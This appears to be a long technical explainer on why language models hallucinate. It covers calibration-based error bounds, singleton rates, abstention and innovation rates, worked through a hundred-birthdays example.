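The birthday row shows that the bound is weak mainly because it must hold with 99% confidence. The corollary follows from Kalai and Vempala's main theorem, which bounds the average shortfall and does not need regularity. For the hundred birthdays, the average shortfall is at most the highest chance that any unseen date is right, 1/365, plus the most that averaging can move, 60/36,500, which total 0.0044. A calibrated model that has seen 60 of the people must therefore have an average error rate of at least 0.4 − 0.0044 = 39.6%, just below the spreading model's 39.9%.

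Markov's inequality uses only this average, and doesn't account for how guesses about 40 different people will hardly ever all succeed together. The 0.82 therefore comes from the method of proof and doesn't suggest that a calibrated model could do much better on birthdays.

### A trade-off between two errors

Moving the calibration error to the other side, and leaving out the small terms, gives

generation error rate + calibration error ≳ singleton rate

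Miao and Kearns read the theorem this way, as a relation between three quantities. A developer can lower the generation error rate by accepting more calibration error, but the sum can't go much below the singleton rate. The hundred birthdays, with a missing mass of 0.4, show the exchange:

| Model | Generation error rate | Calibration error | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank model | 0.997 | 0 | 0.997 |
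| Spreading model, 0.4 for unseen people | 0.399 | 0 | 0.399 |
| The same with 0.3 for unseen people | 0.299 | 0.1 | 0.399 |
| The same with 0.1 for unseen people | 0.100 | 0.3 | 0.400 |
| Memoriser | 0 | 0.4 | 0.400 |
| Perfect model | 0 | 0 | 0 |

From the spreading model to the memoriser, calibration error rises by almost exactly as much as generation error falls. The blank model is far above the floor because it also generates wrong dates for people whose birthdays are in the training data. The perfect model is below the floor, but an algorithm could learn it from these data only by guessing all 40 missing birthdays correctly, which has a chance of 1 in 365^40.

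Miao and Kearns warn against treating the relation as an equation. When they tried to fit exact coefficients for the singleton rate and the calibration error, the values changed considerably with the type of model, its capacity and the data. The theorem sets only a lower bound on the sum, so there is no reason to expect the coefficients to be stable.

The jump in level-set error seen in the four-statement example can also lower the floor. If rounding errors of up to 1% gave each statement that the spreading model can generate its own level set, the calibration error would jump from zero to about 0.4. The theorem would then allow a generation error rate of almost zero, although the model still generated falsehoods about 40% of the time. With logarithmic bins (ε = 0.1), the calibration error stays below 0.01 and the floor stays near 40%. The theorem is therefore informative about a real model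 only when calibration error is measured with bins.

### A model that sits on the floor

Could a better proof show that calibrated models must make many more errors than the singleton rate? Kalai and Vempala show that it couldn't, at least not in general, by describing an algorithm that is nearly calibrated and has a generation error rate no higher than the singleton rate. It works as follows:

1. List the statements in the training data and compute the singleton rate.
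2. Divide a share of probability equal to the singleton rate evenly among all unseen statements.
3. Divide the rest evenly among the seen statements.

With the 91 birthday texts, the result is almost the same as for the recalibrated memoriser, except that the unseen statements share a total probability of 0.407 instead of 0.4. The generation error rate is 0.406.

The model has two level sets, the seen statements and the unseen ones. Its calibration error is the difference between the singleton rate and the missing mass, which here is 0.407 − 0.4 = 0.007. For a million texts, the Good–Turing bound keeps this error below 0.0073 at 99% confidence. The argument doesn't assume regularity or truth sparsity, so it applies to any world that the theorem covers.

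Kalai and Vempala admit that the algorithm is inefficient, because it has to list every plausible statement, and that it isn't a good language model, because it generates a celebrity's birthday no more often than a private person's. But it shows that calibration alone doesn't force a model to err more often than the singleton rate. If a nearly calibrated model does err more often, there is another cause, such as a failure to remember facts that the training data repeat. Kalai and colleagues construct a similar algorithm for models that answer questions and may decline to answer.

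### Lunches and article references

The floor depends on the kind of fact. Kalai and Vempala extend their theorem to several kinds at once, with a separate singleton rate and calibration error for each. This increases the allowances for chance. For ten kinds of fact, a million texts and 99% confidence, the sampling term rises from 0.006 to 0.007, and the sparsity term becomes ten times larger.

A post about what somebody ate for lunch, where and why, is usually the only record of that meal. Kalai and Vempala suppose that half of such posts state a fact that appears nowhere else in the training data. A calibrated model would then invent about half of the lunches it generates.

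References to research articles are different, because people publish articles to get them noticed. Even an article that nobody cites tends to appear on its authors' CVs, on their institutions' web pages and in several indexes. A large training set should therefore contain almost every reference many times, except perhaps those published in the last day or so. The missing mass for references is then close to zero, and so is the floor.

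Yet invented references are among the best-known errors of language models. Kalai and Vempala mention a court that fined lawyers $5,000 for submitting research citing cases a model had made up. If their argument is right, calibration does not explain such errors. They suggest that limited capacity might, since a model's parameters have to store many kinds of information besides titles. This would also explain why it helps to let a model consult a database of references, even one built entirely from its own training data.

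The argument is plausible, but its figures are imagined rather than counted. Kalai and Vempala ask what facts could appear only once in a training set that covers most of the web, and suggest the unremarkable contents of documents such as public meeting notes. The theorem gives a number for the error floor only after someone has counted how much of a real training set consists of such facts.

### Do singletons disappear as the data grow?

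If there are only 100 birthdays to learn, enough text will mention each of them several times, and the singleton rate will fall to zero. But Kalai and Vempala argue that with power-law data, a constant fraction of the items often appears exactly once, however large the dataset becomes.

When the probabilities of facts follow a power law, the share of distinct facts seen only once (singletons) stays constant as the number of texts grows, but the singleton rate falls. Ben-Hamou and colleagues state the relevant theorem, which is due to Samuel Karlin. Suppose the probability of the j-th most common fact is proportional to j^(−1/α), for some α between 0 and 1. After n texts, the number of different facts seen grows in proportion to n^α, and a share α of them are singletons. The singleton rate is the number of singletons divided by n, so it falls in proportion to n^(α−1).

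With α = ½, the second most common fact is a quarter as common as the first, the third a ninth as common, and so on. A million texts then contain about 1,380 different facts, of which 690 appear once, so the singleton rate is 0.07%. A hundred million texts contain about 13,800 different facts, and half of them, 6,900, still appear only once. There are ten times as many singletons but a hundred times as many texts, so the singleton rate falls to 0.007% and the floor is ten times lower.

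The decline is much slower when rare facts make up more of the text. If probabilities fall as j^(−1.1), α is about 0.91, and a hundredfold increase in data lowers the singleton rate by only about a third. So the floor falls with more text even though the share of singletons stays constant. When the tail of rare facts is long enough, though, it falls very slowly.

Developers could check which case applies to them by estimating α. Ben-Hamou and colleagues show that, for such distributions, the number of singletons divided by the number of different facts is a reliable estimate of α when the sample is large. These results assume infinitely many facts, but Kalai and Vempala's list is finite, so once the texts have covered nearly all of it, the singleton rate will fall faster than the power law predicts.

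### What removing duplicates does to the count

Developers rarely train on raw text. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes cutting a collection of web pages from 38.7 billion documents to 9.7 billion by removing exact copies, near-copies and repeated filler text.

Removing duplicates raises the singleton rate. If a fact appears only in two copies of the same text, deleting one copy makes the fact a singleton and also shrinks the dataset. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) found that most groups of near-duplicates in C4, a large collection of web text, were pairs. There were about 1.8 million such pairs, although one group had 250,933 members.

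In the birthday example, suppose that ten of the 60 people appear exactly twice, each in two copies of the same text. Removing the extra copies leaves 81 texts and 47 singletons, which raises the singleton rate from 0.41 to 0.58. If all the repetitions were copies, removing them would leave 60 texts, all of them singletons, and the rate would be 1. The missing mass stays at 0.4 throughout, because deleting copies does not change which people appear in the training data or what people write.

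The Good–Turing estimate fails after deduplication because the remaining texts are no longer independent draws from real text. But the count before deduplication isn't always right either. *Olmo 3* attributes some of the duplicates to repeated visits to the same website. If a crawler collected a birthday twice from one page, counting it as a repeated fact makes the singleton rate too low, because the second copy doesn't show that people state the birthday more often. The best count would remove copies that the collection process created and keep those that reflect how often people state the fact, but this is hard in practice.

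Adding copies distorts the count in the other direction. If a developer duplicates all 91 texts, every fact appears at least twice and the singleton rate drops to zero, but the model has learned nothing about the other 40 people. Developers now choose how often to repeat their texts. *K2-V2* (2025), a report on another open model, describes combining the removal of duplicates with selective repetition to control the data distribution directly rather than inherit it from the sources. Miao and Kearns object to removing duplicates everywhere, because repeating some training examples reduced generation errors in their experiments. The theorem implies that such repetition must work by raising the calibration error, because it can't reduce the missing mass.

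Estimating the floor for a real model therefore requires knowing how often each text occurred before the developers edited the collection. Some datasets preserve part of this information. *FineWeb2* (2025), a collection of web text in many languages, kept one document from each group of near-duplicates but recorded the size of each group so that some documents could be repeated later. Even with such records, one would still have to find texts that state the same fact in different words, which software that looks for copied text does not detect.

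## What changes when the model answers questions and may say "I don't know"?

Kalai and Vempala's theorem concerns a model that produces statements unprompted and cannot decline. Most people use language models by asking them questions, and "I don't know" is an acceptable reply to a question one cannot answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kalai and colleagues, extends the theory to questions and abstention. (The journal version is their *Nature* article on accuracy incentives.) The paper also uses a different proof, which compares generating an answer with the easier task of judging whether a given answer is valid.

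### Valid replies and false replies

Each piece of text is now a pair, a question c and a reply r. Every question has a list of plausible replies, some valid and the rest false. If all dates have the same format, "When was Ana born?" has two valid replies, the correct date and "I don't know", and 364 false ones. The data distribution p(r|c) is how often reply r follows question c in real text, and the model distribution g(r|c) is how often the model gives that reply. The generation error rate is the share of the model's replies that are false, with each question weighted by how often people ask it. As before, real text contains no false replies.

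Kalai and colleagues assume that users ask the model the same mix of questions that its training data contain. They concede that this is unrealistic and expect more errors when the mix differs. For example, if users asked only about people missing from the training data, nearly every date the model gave would be wrong.

### Turning the model into a classifier

A classifier labels the reply in each question-reply pair as valid or false. Half of the pairs come from real text, so they are valid. For the other half, questions are drawn in proportion to how often people ask them, and each is paired with one of its false replies at random. The classification error is the share of pairs that the classifier labels wrongly, which is 50% for random guessing.

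We can apply this test to any language model. Let K be the smallest number of false replies that any question has, which is 364 for birthdays. The model classifies a reply r to a question c as "valid" if g(r|c) is above 1/K, and as "false" otherwise. The miscalibration measure δ is still |g(A) − p(A)|, but the set A now contains the pairs with g(r|c) above 1/K.

Suppose real text always answers the question about Ben's birthday with the correct date, but the model has learned nothing about Ben and gives each of the 365 dates a probability of 1/365. That is just below the threshold of 1/364, so the model classifies every date as false. It misclassifies only the true date, but that date makes up half of the test, so the classification error is 50%. When the model has to produce a date, it is wrong 364/365 = 99.7% of the time, about twice as often.

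Theorem 1 of the 2025 paper generalises this relation. If k is the largest number of valid replies that any question has, then

generation error rate ≥ 2 × classification error − k/K − δ

For Ben, δ is 0 and k is 2, because "I don't know" is also a valid reply. The right-hand side is therefore 1 − 2/364 = 99.5%, just below the actual error rate of 99.7%. The theorem holds for every error-free data distribution and every model, however it was trained.

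The proof deals separately with replies above and below the threshold. The classifier wrongly accepts any false reply above the threshold, and the model generates that reply with a probability of more than 1/K when asked the question. The examiner uses false replies half of the time and has at least K to choose from, so this one appears in at most 1/(2K) of the tests on that question. False replies above the threshold therefore add at least twice as much to the generation error rate as to the classification error.

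Below the threshold, the classifier's mistake is to reject valid replies. Let B be the set of all pairs below the threshold. Real text supplies half of the test, so these mistakes add p(B)/2 to the classification error, and therefore p(B) to twice that error. The model generates replies from B with a probability of at least p(B) − δ, by the definition of δ. Valid replies from B make up at most k/K of the model's output, because a question has at most k valid replies and each of those in B has a probability of at most 1/K. False replies from B therefore make up at least p(B) − δ − k/K of the output. Adding the two parts gives the theorem.

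K is the smallest number of false replies to any question, so a single true-or-false question among them makes K equal to 1 and the bound useless. Applying the theorem to each kind of question separately fixes this.

In their lecture notes *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026) check the theorem against three models that never generate a falsehood. A perfect model is calibrated and classifies almost everything correctly. A model that always replies "I don't know" rejects every other valid reply, but its δ is close to 1, so the bound is consistent with it making no errors. The third model picks a valid statement at random, and they give it a δ of zero because they treat the valid statements and the training data as the same set. If real text also contains valid statements that are missing from the training data, a model that only repeats its training data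 is the memoriser from the hundred-birthdays example, with a δ of 0.4.

### Why some replies are impossible to classify

Theorem 1 alone does not show that errors are unavoidable, because the classifier comes from the same model, and a perfect model would pass the test. A proof that errors are unavoidable must also show that no algorithm could learn to pass the test from the available data.

In learning theory, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension measures this difficulty. It is the largest number of cases for which every pattern of "valid" and "false" labels is possible. For example, any subset of 100 people could have been born on 4 March, so all 2¹⁰⁰ patterns of labels for the claim "born on 4 March" are possible, and knowing 99 of the labels reveals nothing about the last. The dimension is therefore 100, and it grows with the number of people. Grammar has a much shorter description, so a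 model can learn it from far fewer examples than there are sentences.

Kalai and colleagues turn this into a simple model of arbitrary facts. Each question c has a list of possible answers, and the correct one is chosen uniformly at random, independently of all other questions. In real text, the reply is the correct answer with probability α_c, which can vary between questions, and "I don't know" otherwise. The learning algorithm may be given α_c and the frequency of each question, but it can learn the correct answers only from the n question-and-reply pairs in the training data.

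The singleton rate is now the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, divided by n. Replies of "I don't know" count towards n but not as answers, so a question that appears four times with "I don't know" and once with a date is a singleton. By the Good–Turing argument, this rate estimates the missing mass, which is now the probability that a fresh pair contains an answer to a question never answered in the training data.

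Every classifier has an average error of exactly 50% on a question when the training data contain no information about its answer, because we can treat the correct answer as drawn at random after training. Suppose the classifier accepts 73 of Ben's 365 possible dates. It then rejects the correct date with probability 292/365 = 80% and accepts a random false date with probability 20%. These average to 50%, as they would for any number of accepted dates. Theorem 1 doubles this error to 100%, so almost the whole missing mass becomes generation error unless δ is large.

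### From a singleton rate to an error rate

Theorem 2 states the result in two halves. For any learning algorithm, with probability at least 99%,

generation error rate ≥ singleton rate − 2/K − (35 + 6 ln n)/√n − δ

The 2 appears because each question has two valid replies, the correct answer and "I don't know". The √n term allows for an unrepresentative singleton rate and for lucky guesses.

The other half shows that the floor can hardly be higher. If L is the largest number of false replies to any question, there is an efficient algorithm with δ = 0 and, with probability at least 99%,

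generation error rate ≤ singleton rate − singleton rate/(L + 1) + 13/√n

This algorithm memorises every answer in the training data. It outputs "I don't know" for each question as often as real text does, and when the answer isn't in that data, it divides the remaining probability evenly among all the possible answers. The model it produces is calibrated at every threshold, not just at 1/K. But the algorithm needs α_c for every question as an input, and a real algorithm would have to estimate it.

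With a singleton rate of 20%, 364 false dates per person and δ = 0, the two halves give the following limits:

| Training examples | Lower bound in Theorem 2 | Lower bound from the same proof, without its last simplifications | Upper bound for the calibrated algorithm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | below 0 | 11.1% | 24.1% |
| 1 million | 7.7% | 16.7% | 21.2% |
| 1 billion | 18.9% | 19.4% | 20.0% |

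The figure of 7.7% for a million examples is low mostly because of how Kalai and colleagues simplified the formula. Near the end of the proof, they replace several square roots of logarithms with a single, larger expression. Keeping the original terms reduces the allowance for chance from 0.118 to 0.027.

"Why Language Models Hallucinate" states the result more simply in its introduction: if 20% of birthday facts appear exactly once in the training data, base models should get at least 20% of birthday facts wrong. This is a fair approximation only if "20% of birthday facts" means 20% of the training examples, not 20% of the different birthdays in them. The error rate is likewise a share of replies, so a celebrity's birthday counts more than a private person's.

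### When a calibrated model says "I don't know"

Suppose people ask about the 100 birthdays equally often. In real text, 90% of replies give the correct date and 10% are "I don't know", whoever the question is about. The training data include the correct date for 60 of the people. The missing mass is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, because 40% of questions are about the other 40 people, and 90% of real replies to those questions give the date.

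The algorithm from Theorem 2 produces a model that says "I don't know" to 10% of questions, both for the 60 people whose birthdays it has memorised and for the 40 whose birthdays it has never seen. It lacks the answer to 40% of all the questions, but gives a random date for 90% of those. The table compares it with four other models.

| Replies about the 60 known people | Replies about the other 40 | "I don't know" overall | False replies | δ | Floor from Theorem 1 |
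|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in real text | 10% "I don't know", otherwise a random date | 10% | 35.9% | 0 | 35.5% |
| As in real text | 10% "I don't know", otherwise one fixed guess per person | 10% | 35.9% | 0.36 | below 0 |
| As in real text | Always "I don't know" | 46% | 0% | 0.36 | below 0 |
| Always the correct date | Always "I don't know" | 40% | 0% | 0.42 | below 0 |
| Always "I don't know" | Always "I don't know" | 100% | 0% | 0.90 | below 0 |

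Most people would prefer the model that gives a date when it has one and abstains otherwise. It is badly miscalibrated, with a δ of 0.42. Most of this comes from abstaining on the 40 unknown people, where real text usually gives a date. The rest comes from always giving a date for the 60 known people, where real text sometimes says "I don't know".

However, a miscalibrated model does not necessarily make fewer errors. The model with one fixed guess per person has the same δ as the model that abstains on unknown people, but on average it makes as many errors as the calibrated one. It has put its probability on single dates that are nearly always wrong, and δ is the same whether the extra probability above the threshold goes to a false date or to "I don't know".

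δ doesn't fix the rate of abstention either. If a model replaced correct dates for known people with "I don't know", both replies would be above the threshold and δ would not change. Log loss does detect the difference. The rescaling argument for a small δ works just as well for the set of all "I don't know" replies: unless the model gives them as often as real text does, multiplying their probabilities by a single factor lowers the loss. Training on text therefore pushes the overall rate of "I don't know" towards the rate in that text.

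That rate depends on what the writers knew. Someone writing an obituary knows the date of birth, so a model trained on obituaries learns to follow a name with a date. Kalai and Vempala give the example of a prompt that asks for the names of the "15 Elves of San Salami", who don't exist. A model is unlikely to break off and write "I don't know", because the training text contains few such retractions.

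*Internal Knowledge Without External Expression* (2026) reports a test of this on base models, including GPT-2 and some Japanese models. For each question, the researchers drew 30 replies and counted phrases such as "not sure" and "perhaps". No model used them significantly more often for questions outside its training data than for questions inside it, although the models' probabilities showed that the unfamiliar questions were harder to predict. The researchers attribute the low rates to the style of the training text, since Wikipedia rarely uses such phrases. They used only 30 questions for GPT-2 and 10 for the Japanese models, so they could easily have missed a moderate difference.

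More abstention in the training text would lower the floor on the error rate without any loss of calibration. If the answer in real text were "I don't know" for half of the questions about the 40 unknown people, the missing mass would fall from 0.36 to 0.20, and so would the calibrated model's error rate.

In the birthday example, the calibrated model gives a known birthday a probability of 0.9 and each possible date for an unknown person about 0.0025, so any cut-off between the two perfectly separates the answers it knows from those it doesn't. Real models rarely separate them so cleanly. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated model that gets 25% of its answers wrong, with confidences chosen to match a calibration diagram by Nakkiran and colleagues. Reducing the error rate to 5% by withholding the least confident answers also withholds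 52% of the correct ones. Good calibration doesn't prevent this, because a calibrated model can still have a large grouping loss.

### How the assumptions differ from the 2024 theorem

Kalai and colleagues describe the 2024 result as a special case of their reduction to classification. The two theorems about arbitrary facts share some assumptions, but each also makes assumptions that the other does not.

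Kalai and Vempala require regularity, which birthdays satisfy only in its relaxed form. The 2025 model fits birthdays directly, since each question has exactly one correct answer, but it requires the correct answers to be independent and equally likely to be any item on the list. Kalai and Vempala's regularity condition does not require independence. For example, the number of true statements can be fixed in advance, so that learning that one is true makes the others slightly less likely.

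Independence makes the allowance for lucky guesses much smaller. The 2024 proof uses Markov's inequality and subtracts 0.82 for birthdays at 99% confidence. The 2025 proof uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far a sum of independent quantities is likely to stray from its average. The number of false dates then affects the bound only through a term of 2/364, or 0.0055. With a singleton rate of 20%, the older bound for birthdays is negative however large the training set is, while the newer one approaches 19.5% as the training set grows.

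The older bound is stronger when there are extremely many false statements and a moderate-sized training set. In the earlier lunch example, with a million falsehoods per truth, a million texts and a singleton rate of 50%, it gives 49.3%. If we instead ask what each person ate and where, Theorem 2 gives only 38.2%, because it makes such a large allowance for chance.

The theorems also subtract different measures of miscalibration. The 2024 bound uses an error over many bins or level sets, and the 2025 bound uses δ.

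### Errors that have nothing to do with missing facts

Kalai and Vempala's theorem covers only arbitrary facts, but Theorem 1 applies whenever a model is bad at telling valid replies from false ones, whatever the reason. Kalai and colleagues use it for models that are too weak for a task. If every classifier obtained by varying the model's parameters and the threshold has an error of at least opt, then the generation error rate is at least 2 × opt − k/K − δ. Their example of such a weak model is DeepSeek-V3, which makes mistakes when counting letters.

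For multiple-choice questions with one correct answer, at least C options and no "I don't know", they prove a version without δ:

generation error rate ≥ 2 × (1 − 1/C) × opt

The proof uses a random threshold between 0 and 1, so the classifier accepts an answer with the probability the model gives it. When every question has C options, the classifier rejects the correct answer at the model's error rate and accepts a random false one at 1/(C − 1) times that rate. The average of these two rates is the classification error for a random threshold, and at least one threshold does no worse than that average. For the trigram model choosing between "his mind" and "her mind", opt is ½, and with C = 2 the bound is also ½. The formula has no δ, so miscalibration can't help this model, which cannot abstain.

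A rule can also be too hard to compute. Kalai and colleagues imagine training text that pairs coded messages with their correct decryptions. Every decryption follows from a secret key, so these facts are not arbitrary in the way that birthdays are. But if the code is secure, no efficient classifier can recognise the right message much better than chance. With a million possible messages and a classification error of at least 49.5%, a calibrated model must give a wrong decryption at least 99% of the time, even though "I don't know" would be a valid reply.

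They discuss two further causes of error without proving bounds for them. A question may be unlike anything in the training text, as when a model is asked whether a pound of feathers is heavier than a pound of lead. The training text may also contain falsehoods, which a model can copy, but Theorem 1 assumes error-free text.

Limited memory can cause errors even about facts that the training data contain. *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* analyses a model that has seen all the true statements and only has to recognise them. When true statements are rare, recognising all of them while wrongly accepting a share ε of the false ones takes about log₂(1/ε) bits of memory per fact. With ten bits per fact, ε is about one in a thousand. If there were a million false statements for every true one, the model would still accept about a thousand false statements per fact. Reducing that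 to one would take about 20 bits per fact.

The paper also proves that if such a model minimises log loss with limited memory, the best use of that memory is to give all true statements high confidence and some false ones exactly the same confidence. The model therefore cannot use its confidence to decide when to abstain.

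## Can a model avoid false statements by giving up calibration?

A model can easily avoid false statements if it doesn't have to predict text well. The memoriser, which generates only the 60 birthdays in its training data, never makes an error. For questions, Kalai and colleagues describe a system that combines a fixed database of questions and answers with a calculator. It can give the chemical symbol for gold or add 3 and 8, and it replies "I don't know" to everything else, so it makes no errors as long as the database is correct. They offer it as a counterexample to the common claim that every language model must hallucinate. Theorem 1 allows such a system because it declines many questions that are answered in real text, which makes its δ large.

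### A model that mostly outputs "yay"

Kalai and Vempala describe a model that outputs the single word "yay" 99% of the time and otherwise generates text from an ordinary language model. This combined model makes errors in at most 1% of its outputs, however inaccurate the ordinary model is. If the ordinary model is the spreading model, the generation error rate falls from 39.9% to 0.4%.

The mixture can still predict long texts well. It gives each real text at least a hundredth of the probability that the ordinary model gave it, so its log loss is higher by at most log₂ 100, or about 6.6 bits per document. GPT-2's perplexity of 23.7 on real text corresponds to about 4.57 bits per word, or 4,570 bits for a 1,000-word document, so an extra 6.6 bits is an increase of about 0.15%. The same increase is large for a single short statement. In the birthday example, it equals 4.61 nats and raises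 the spreading model's prediction error from 2.36 to 6.97, which is worse than the blank model's 5.90.

This is one of Kalai and Vempala's reasons for stating their theorem in terms of calibration instead of log loss. A model that outputs "yay" 99% of the time can have close to the best achievable log loss on long documents and still rarely make a false statement. But its calibration error is 0.99, because real text almost never consists of that word alone. Training on text wouldn't produce such a model, since removing the "yay" outputs would lower its log loss by the 6.6 bits, so a developer would have to add them afterwards.

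Kalai and Vempala also suggest a more sensible mixture, which replaces "yay" with statements from the training data. Suppose a model behaves like the memoriser 99% of the time and like the spreading model 1% of the time. Its generation error rate is again 0.4%. The memoriser's prediction error is infinite, but the mixture's is only 3.90 nats, because the 1% gives some probability to every possible birthday of the 40 missing people.

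### The probability of unseen statements

The memoriser and both mixtures give little or no probability to statements outside the training data. Das and Srivastava call this probability the innovation rate, g(U), where U is the set of unseen statements. A developer can estimate it by generating statements and counting what fraction are not in the training data. Missing mass and calibration error are harder to estimate because both depend on the unknown distribution p.

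The innovation rate explains why some miscalibrated models make few errors and others make many. Each of the following models knows the same 60 birthdays:

| Model | Innovation rate | Calibration error | Generation error rate | Prediction error (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spreading model | 0.40 | 0 | 39.9% | 2.36 |
| Memoriser | 0 | 0.40 | 0% | infinite |
| 99% memoriser, 1% spreading model | 0.004 | 0.396 | 0.4% | 3.90 |
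| One fixed guess for each unknown person | 0.40 | 0.40 | 39.9% on average | infinite |
| Spreading model with 0.8 for unknown people | 0.80 | 0.40 | 79.8% | 2.74 |

Three of these models have a calibration error of 0.40, but their generation error rates are 0%, 39.9% and 79.8%. The memoriser's miscalibration lowers its error rate because it moves probability from unseen statements to seen ones. The model with fixed guesses only moves probability from some unseen statements to others, and the model in the last row moves it in the wrong direction.

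### From innovation to error, and back

Das and Srivastava prove that innovation and hallucination almost always occur together. The simple direction is that hallucination requires innovation. Everything in the training data is true by assumption, so any false statement a model generates must be unseen.

The other direction requires truth sparsity and the part of regularity that gives every unseen statement the same chance of being true. Let M be the largest possible number of true statements. (Das and Srivastava write K, which here already stands for a number of false replies.) At most M of the unseen statements can be true, so each is true with probability at most M/|U|. So if a model gives an unseen statement positive probability, that statement is false with probability at least 1 − M/|U|, and if it is false, the model sometimes hallucinates.

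For example, suppose 100 of a million possible statements are chosen at random to be true, and the training data contain 60 of them. M/|U| is then 100/999,940, or about 0.01%. If a model ever generates an unseen statement, there is at least a 99.99% chance that it sometimes generates a false one.

This result about existence adds little for real models. Kalai and Vempala observe that language models commonly give every possible text some positive probability, so they all hallucinate with some positive probability. The rate is what matters, because nobody will notice if that probability is one in a trillion.

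Das and Srivastava therefore also prove that, for any permitted chance of failure η above M/|U|, the following holds with probability at least 1 − η:

generation error rate ≥ innovation rate × (1 − M/(η|U|))

The proof works like the last steps of the 2024 proof and does not use calibration. On average, at most a share M/|U| of the model's innovation is true, and Markov's inequality limits how often the true share can be much larger. In the example with a million statements and 99% confidence, at least 99% of the innovation must be false. A model with an innovation rate of 0.4 therefore has a generation error rate of at least 39.6%.

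The bound is also stronger than the 2024 bound for birthdays. Birthdays are regular only in the relaxed sense, so they need a version of the theorem in which an unseen statement's chance of being true may exceed the average by a chosen factor, here about 2.5. At 99% confidence, the spreading model's generation error rate must then be at least 12.6%, whereas the 2024 bound was negative. The bound improves because Das and Srivastava subtract a share of the innovation rate, while Kalai and Vempala subtract a fixed amount that can exceed the whole missing mass.

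A different argument works when even a 1% chance of failure is too much. With probability at least 1 − M/|U|,

generation error rate ≥ innovation rate/(M + 1)

A model can either spread its innovation over many unseen statements or concentrate it on a few. If no unseen statement receives more than 1/(M + 1) of the innovation, then even M true statements account for at most M/(M + 1) of it, so at least 1/(M + 1) goes to false ones. If some unseen statement receives more than 1/(M + 1), that statement is false with probability at least 1 − M/|U|, in which case more than 1/(M + 1) of the innovation is false. In the example, this gives 99.99% confidence that the error rate is at least 0.4/101, which is only about 0.4%.

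### What the new theorem removes from the old one

Das and Srivastava show that no amount of training data eliminates hallucination while a model keeps innovating. More data can still help indirectly, by reducing the missing mass and therefore the innovation that calibration requires. Their theorem does not need the 2024 assumption that all unseen statements have the same expected frequency in real text. Without that assumption, the older bound weakens as the training set grows, so it does not rule out eliminating hallucination with enough data.

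To connect innovation with the missing mass, they ask how much of p can leave the unseen statements when one averages it within level sets. In the worst case, a level set contains one unseen truth and nearly all the seen ones, and the unseen truth keeps only about 1/M of its probability. They prove that, whatever the level sets,

innovation rate ≥ missing mass/(M + 1) − calibration error

This makes the floor very low. In the example with a million statements, suppose a perfectly calibrated model is trained on 91 texts and the missing mass is 0.4. At 99% confidence, the 2024 bound with both regularity assumptions gives an error rate of at least 38%. Without the assumption about frequencies, the 2024 bound is below zero and Das and Srivastava's is 0.39%. A calibration error of 0.004 would bring theirs below zero too. They describe the result as a qualitative recovery of the 2024 conclusion,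 which is fair, but it can't replace the singleton rate as an estimate of how often a model errs. Their bound in terms of the innovation rate itself is much more informative.

### A test on customer reviews

Das and Srivastava tested the connection on n-gram models, which predict each word from the previous n − 1 words. They first trained them on artificial personal records containing a name, date of birth, birthplace, degree, university, job and employer. There were 10,000 true records, and any other combination counted as false. Every new record the models generated was false, so the innovation rate equalled the generation error rate. They acknowledge that this might have been expected, since nothing in the data connects a name with an employer.

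They then used 2,350 short customer reviews, with a vocabulary of 3,722 words, and trained models with n from 2 to 7. A generated text counted as innovative if it was not in the training data and as a hallucination if it could not be a review. The researchers judged about 900 texts themselves and also used four language models as judges. For every judge, the hallucination rate closely followed the innovation rate across the six values of n.

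The judges in this experiment were mostly separating readable reviews from gibberish, rather than true statements from false ones. "The food was cold" can be a good review whether or not the food was cold. An n-gram model with a short context produces a lot of gibberish, while one with a long context mostly copies, which lowers both the innovation rate and the hallucination rate. A modern language model can write many new reviews that pass for real ones, so its innovation rate would be high and its hallucination rate, in this sense, close to zero. Das and Srivastava say it is unclear whether the relationship between the two rates holds for modern models.

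Counting exact matches also treats a reworded fact as new. The researchers therefore tried a second measure, in which a text counts as new only if its meaning, as represented by a small language model, is not too close to that of any training text. The results were similar for reviews. For birthdays, however, this measure could easily misclassify texts, because "Ana was born on 4 March" and "Ana was born on 5 March" are very similar sentences, and at most one is true.

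Many products give a model access to documents when it answers, which enlarges the set of statements it can repeat. Das and Srivastava suggest treating those documents as part of the training data. The combined system can still generate statements that are in neither the documents nor the original training data, which may be why access to documents reduces errors without eliminating them. Repeating selected training examples, as Miao and Kearns did, should also help to the extent that it moves probability towards statements in the training data.

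Banning all unseen statements would be too crude, because it would also stop a model from stating systematic facts that nobody has written down. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a model might first learn to distinguish systematic facts from arbitrary ones, and then make unseen statements only about the systematic ones.

### Theories that do not assume calibration

Several other theories imply, without assuming calibration, that errors are unavoidable or that avoiding them involves a tradeoff. They define an error differently, so they aren't direct alternatives to the singleton rate as an explanation of wrong birthdays.

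Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, consider a generator that sees more and more valid strings from an unknown language, but gets no examples labelled invalid and no corrections. As Das and Srivastava explain, classical results show that such a learner cannot always identify the language, but Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that it can eventually generate new strings that are all valid. This innovation without error doesn't contradict the result about innovation, because the valid strings here follow a rule, whereas under regularity no unseen statement is more likely to be true than another.

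For example, suppose the valid strings are the multiples of some unknown whole number, and the first two examples are 12 and 18. The unknown number must divide both, so it is 1, 2, 3 or 6. Multiples of 6 are valid in all four cases, so the generator can safely produce 24, 30 and 42. But if the number is 2, the generator misses 20, which it can't safely add because 20 would be an error if the number were 3 or 6.

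More examples would eventually settle that case, but the dilemma remains for many collections of languages. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2025) study it in *On the Limits of Language Generation*. According to Kalai and colleagues, this line of work shows that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training data must either generate invalid strings or lose breadth by missing some valid ones. This theory counts only invalid strings as errors and ignores how often the model generates each string, so a model could cover every valid string and still be badly calibrated because it generates rare ones far too often.

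*No Free Lunch* (Wu, Grama and Szpankowski, 2025) also concludes that hallucination is unavoidable. Its argument uses learning theory and does not assume calibration. Any such result must require more of a model than truthful output, because otherwise the memoriser, or a model that always abstains, would be a counterexample.

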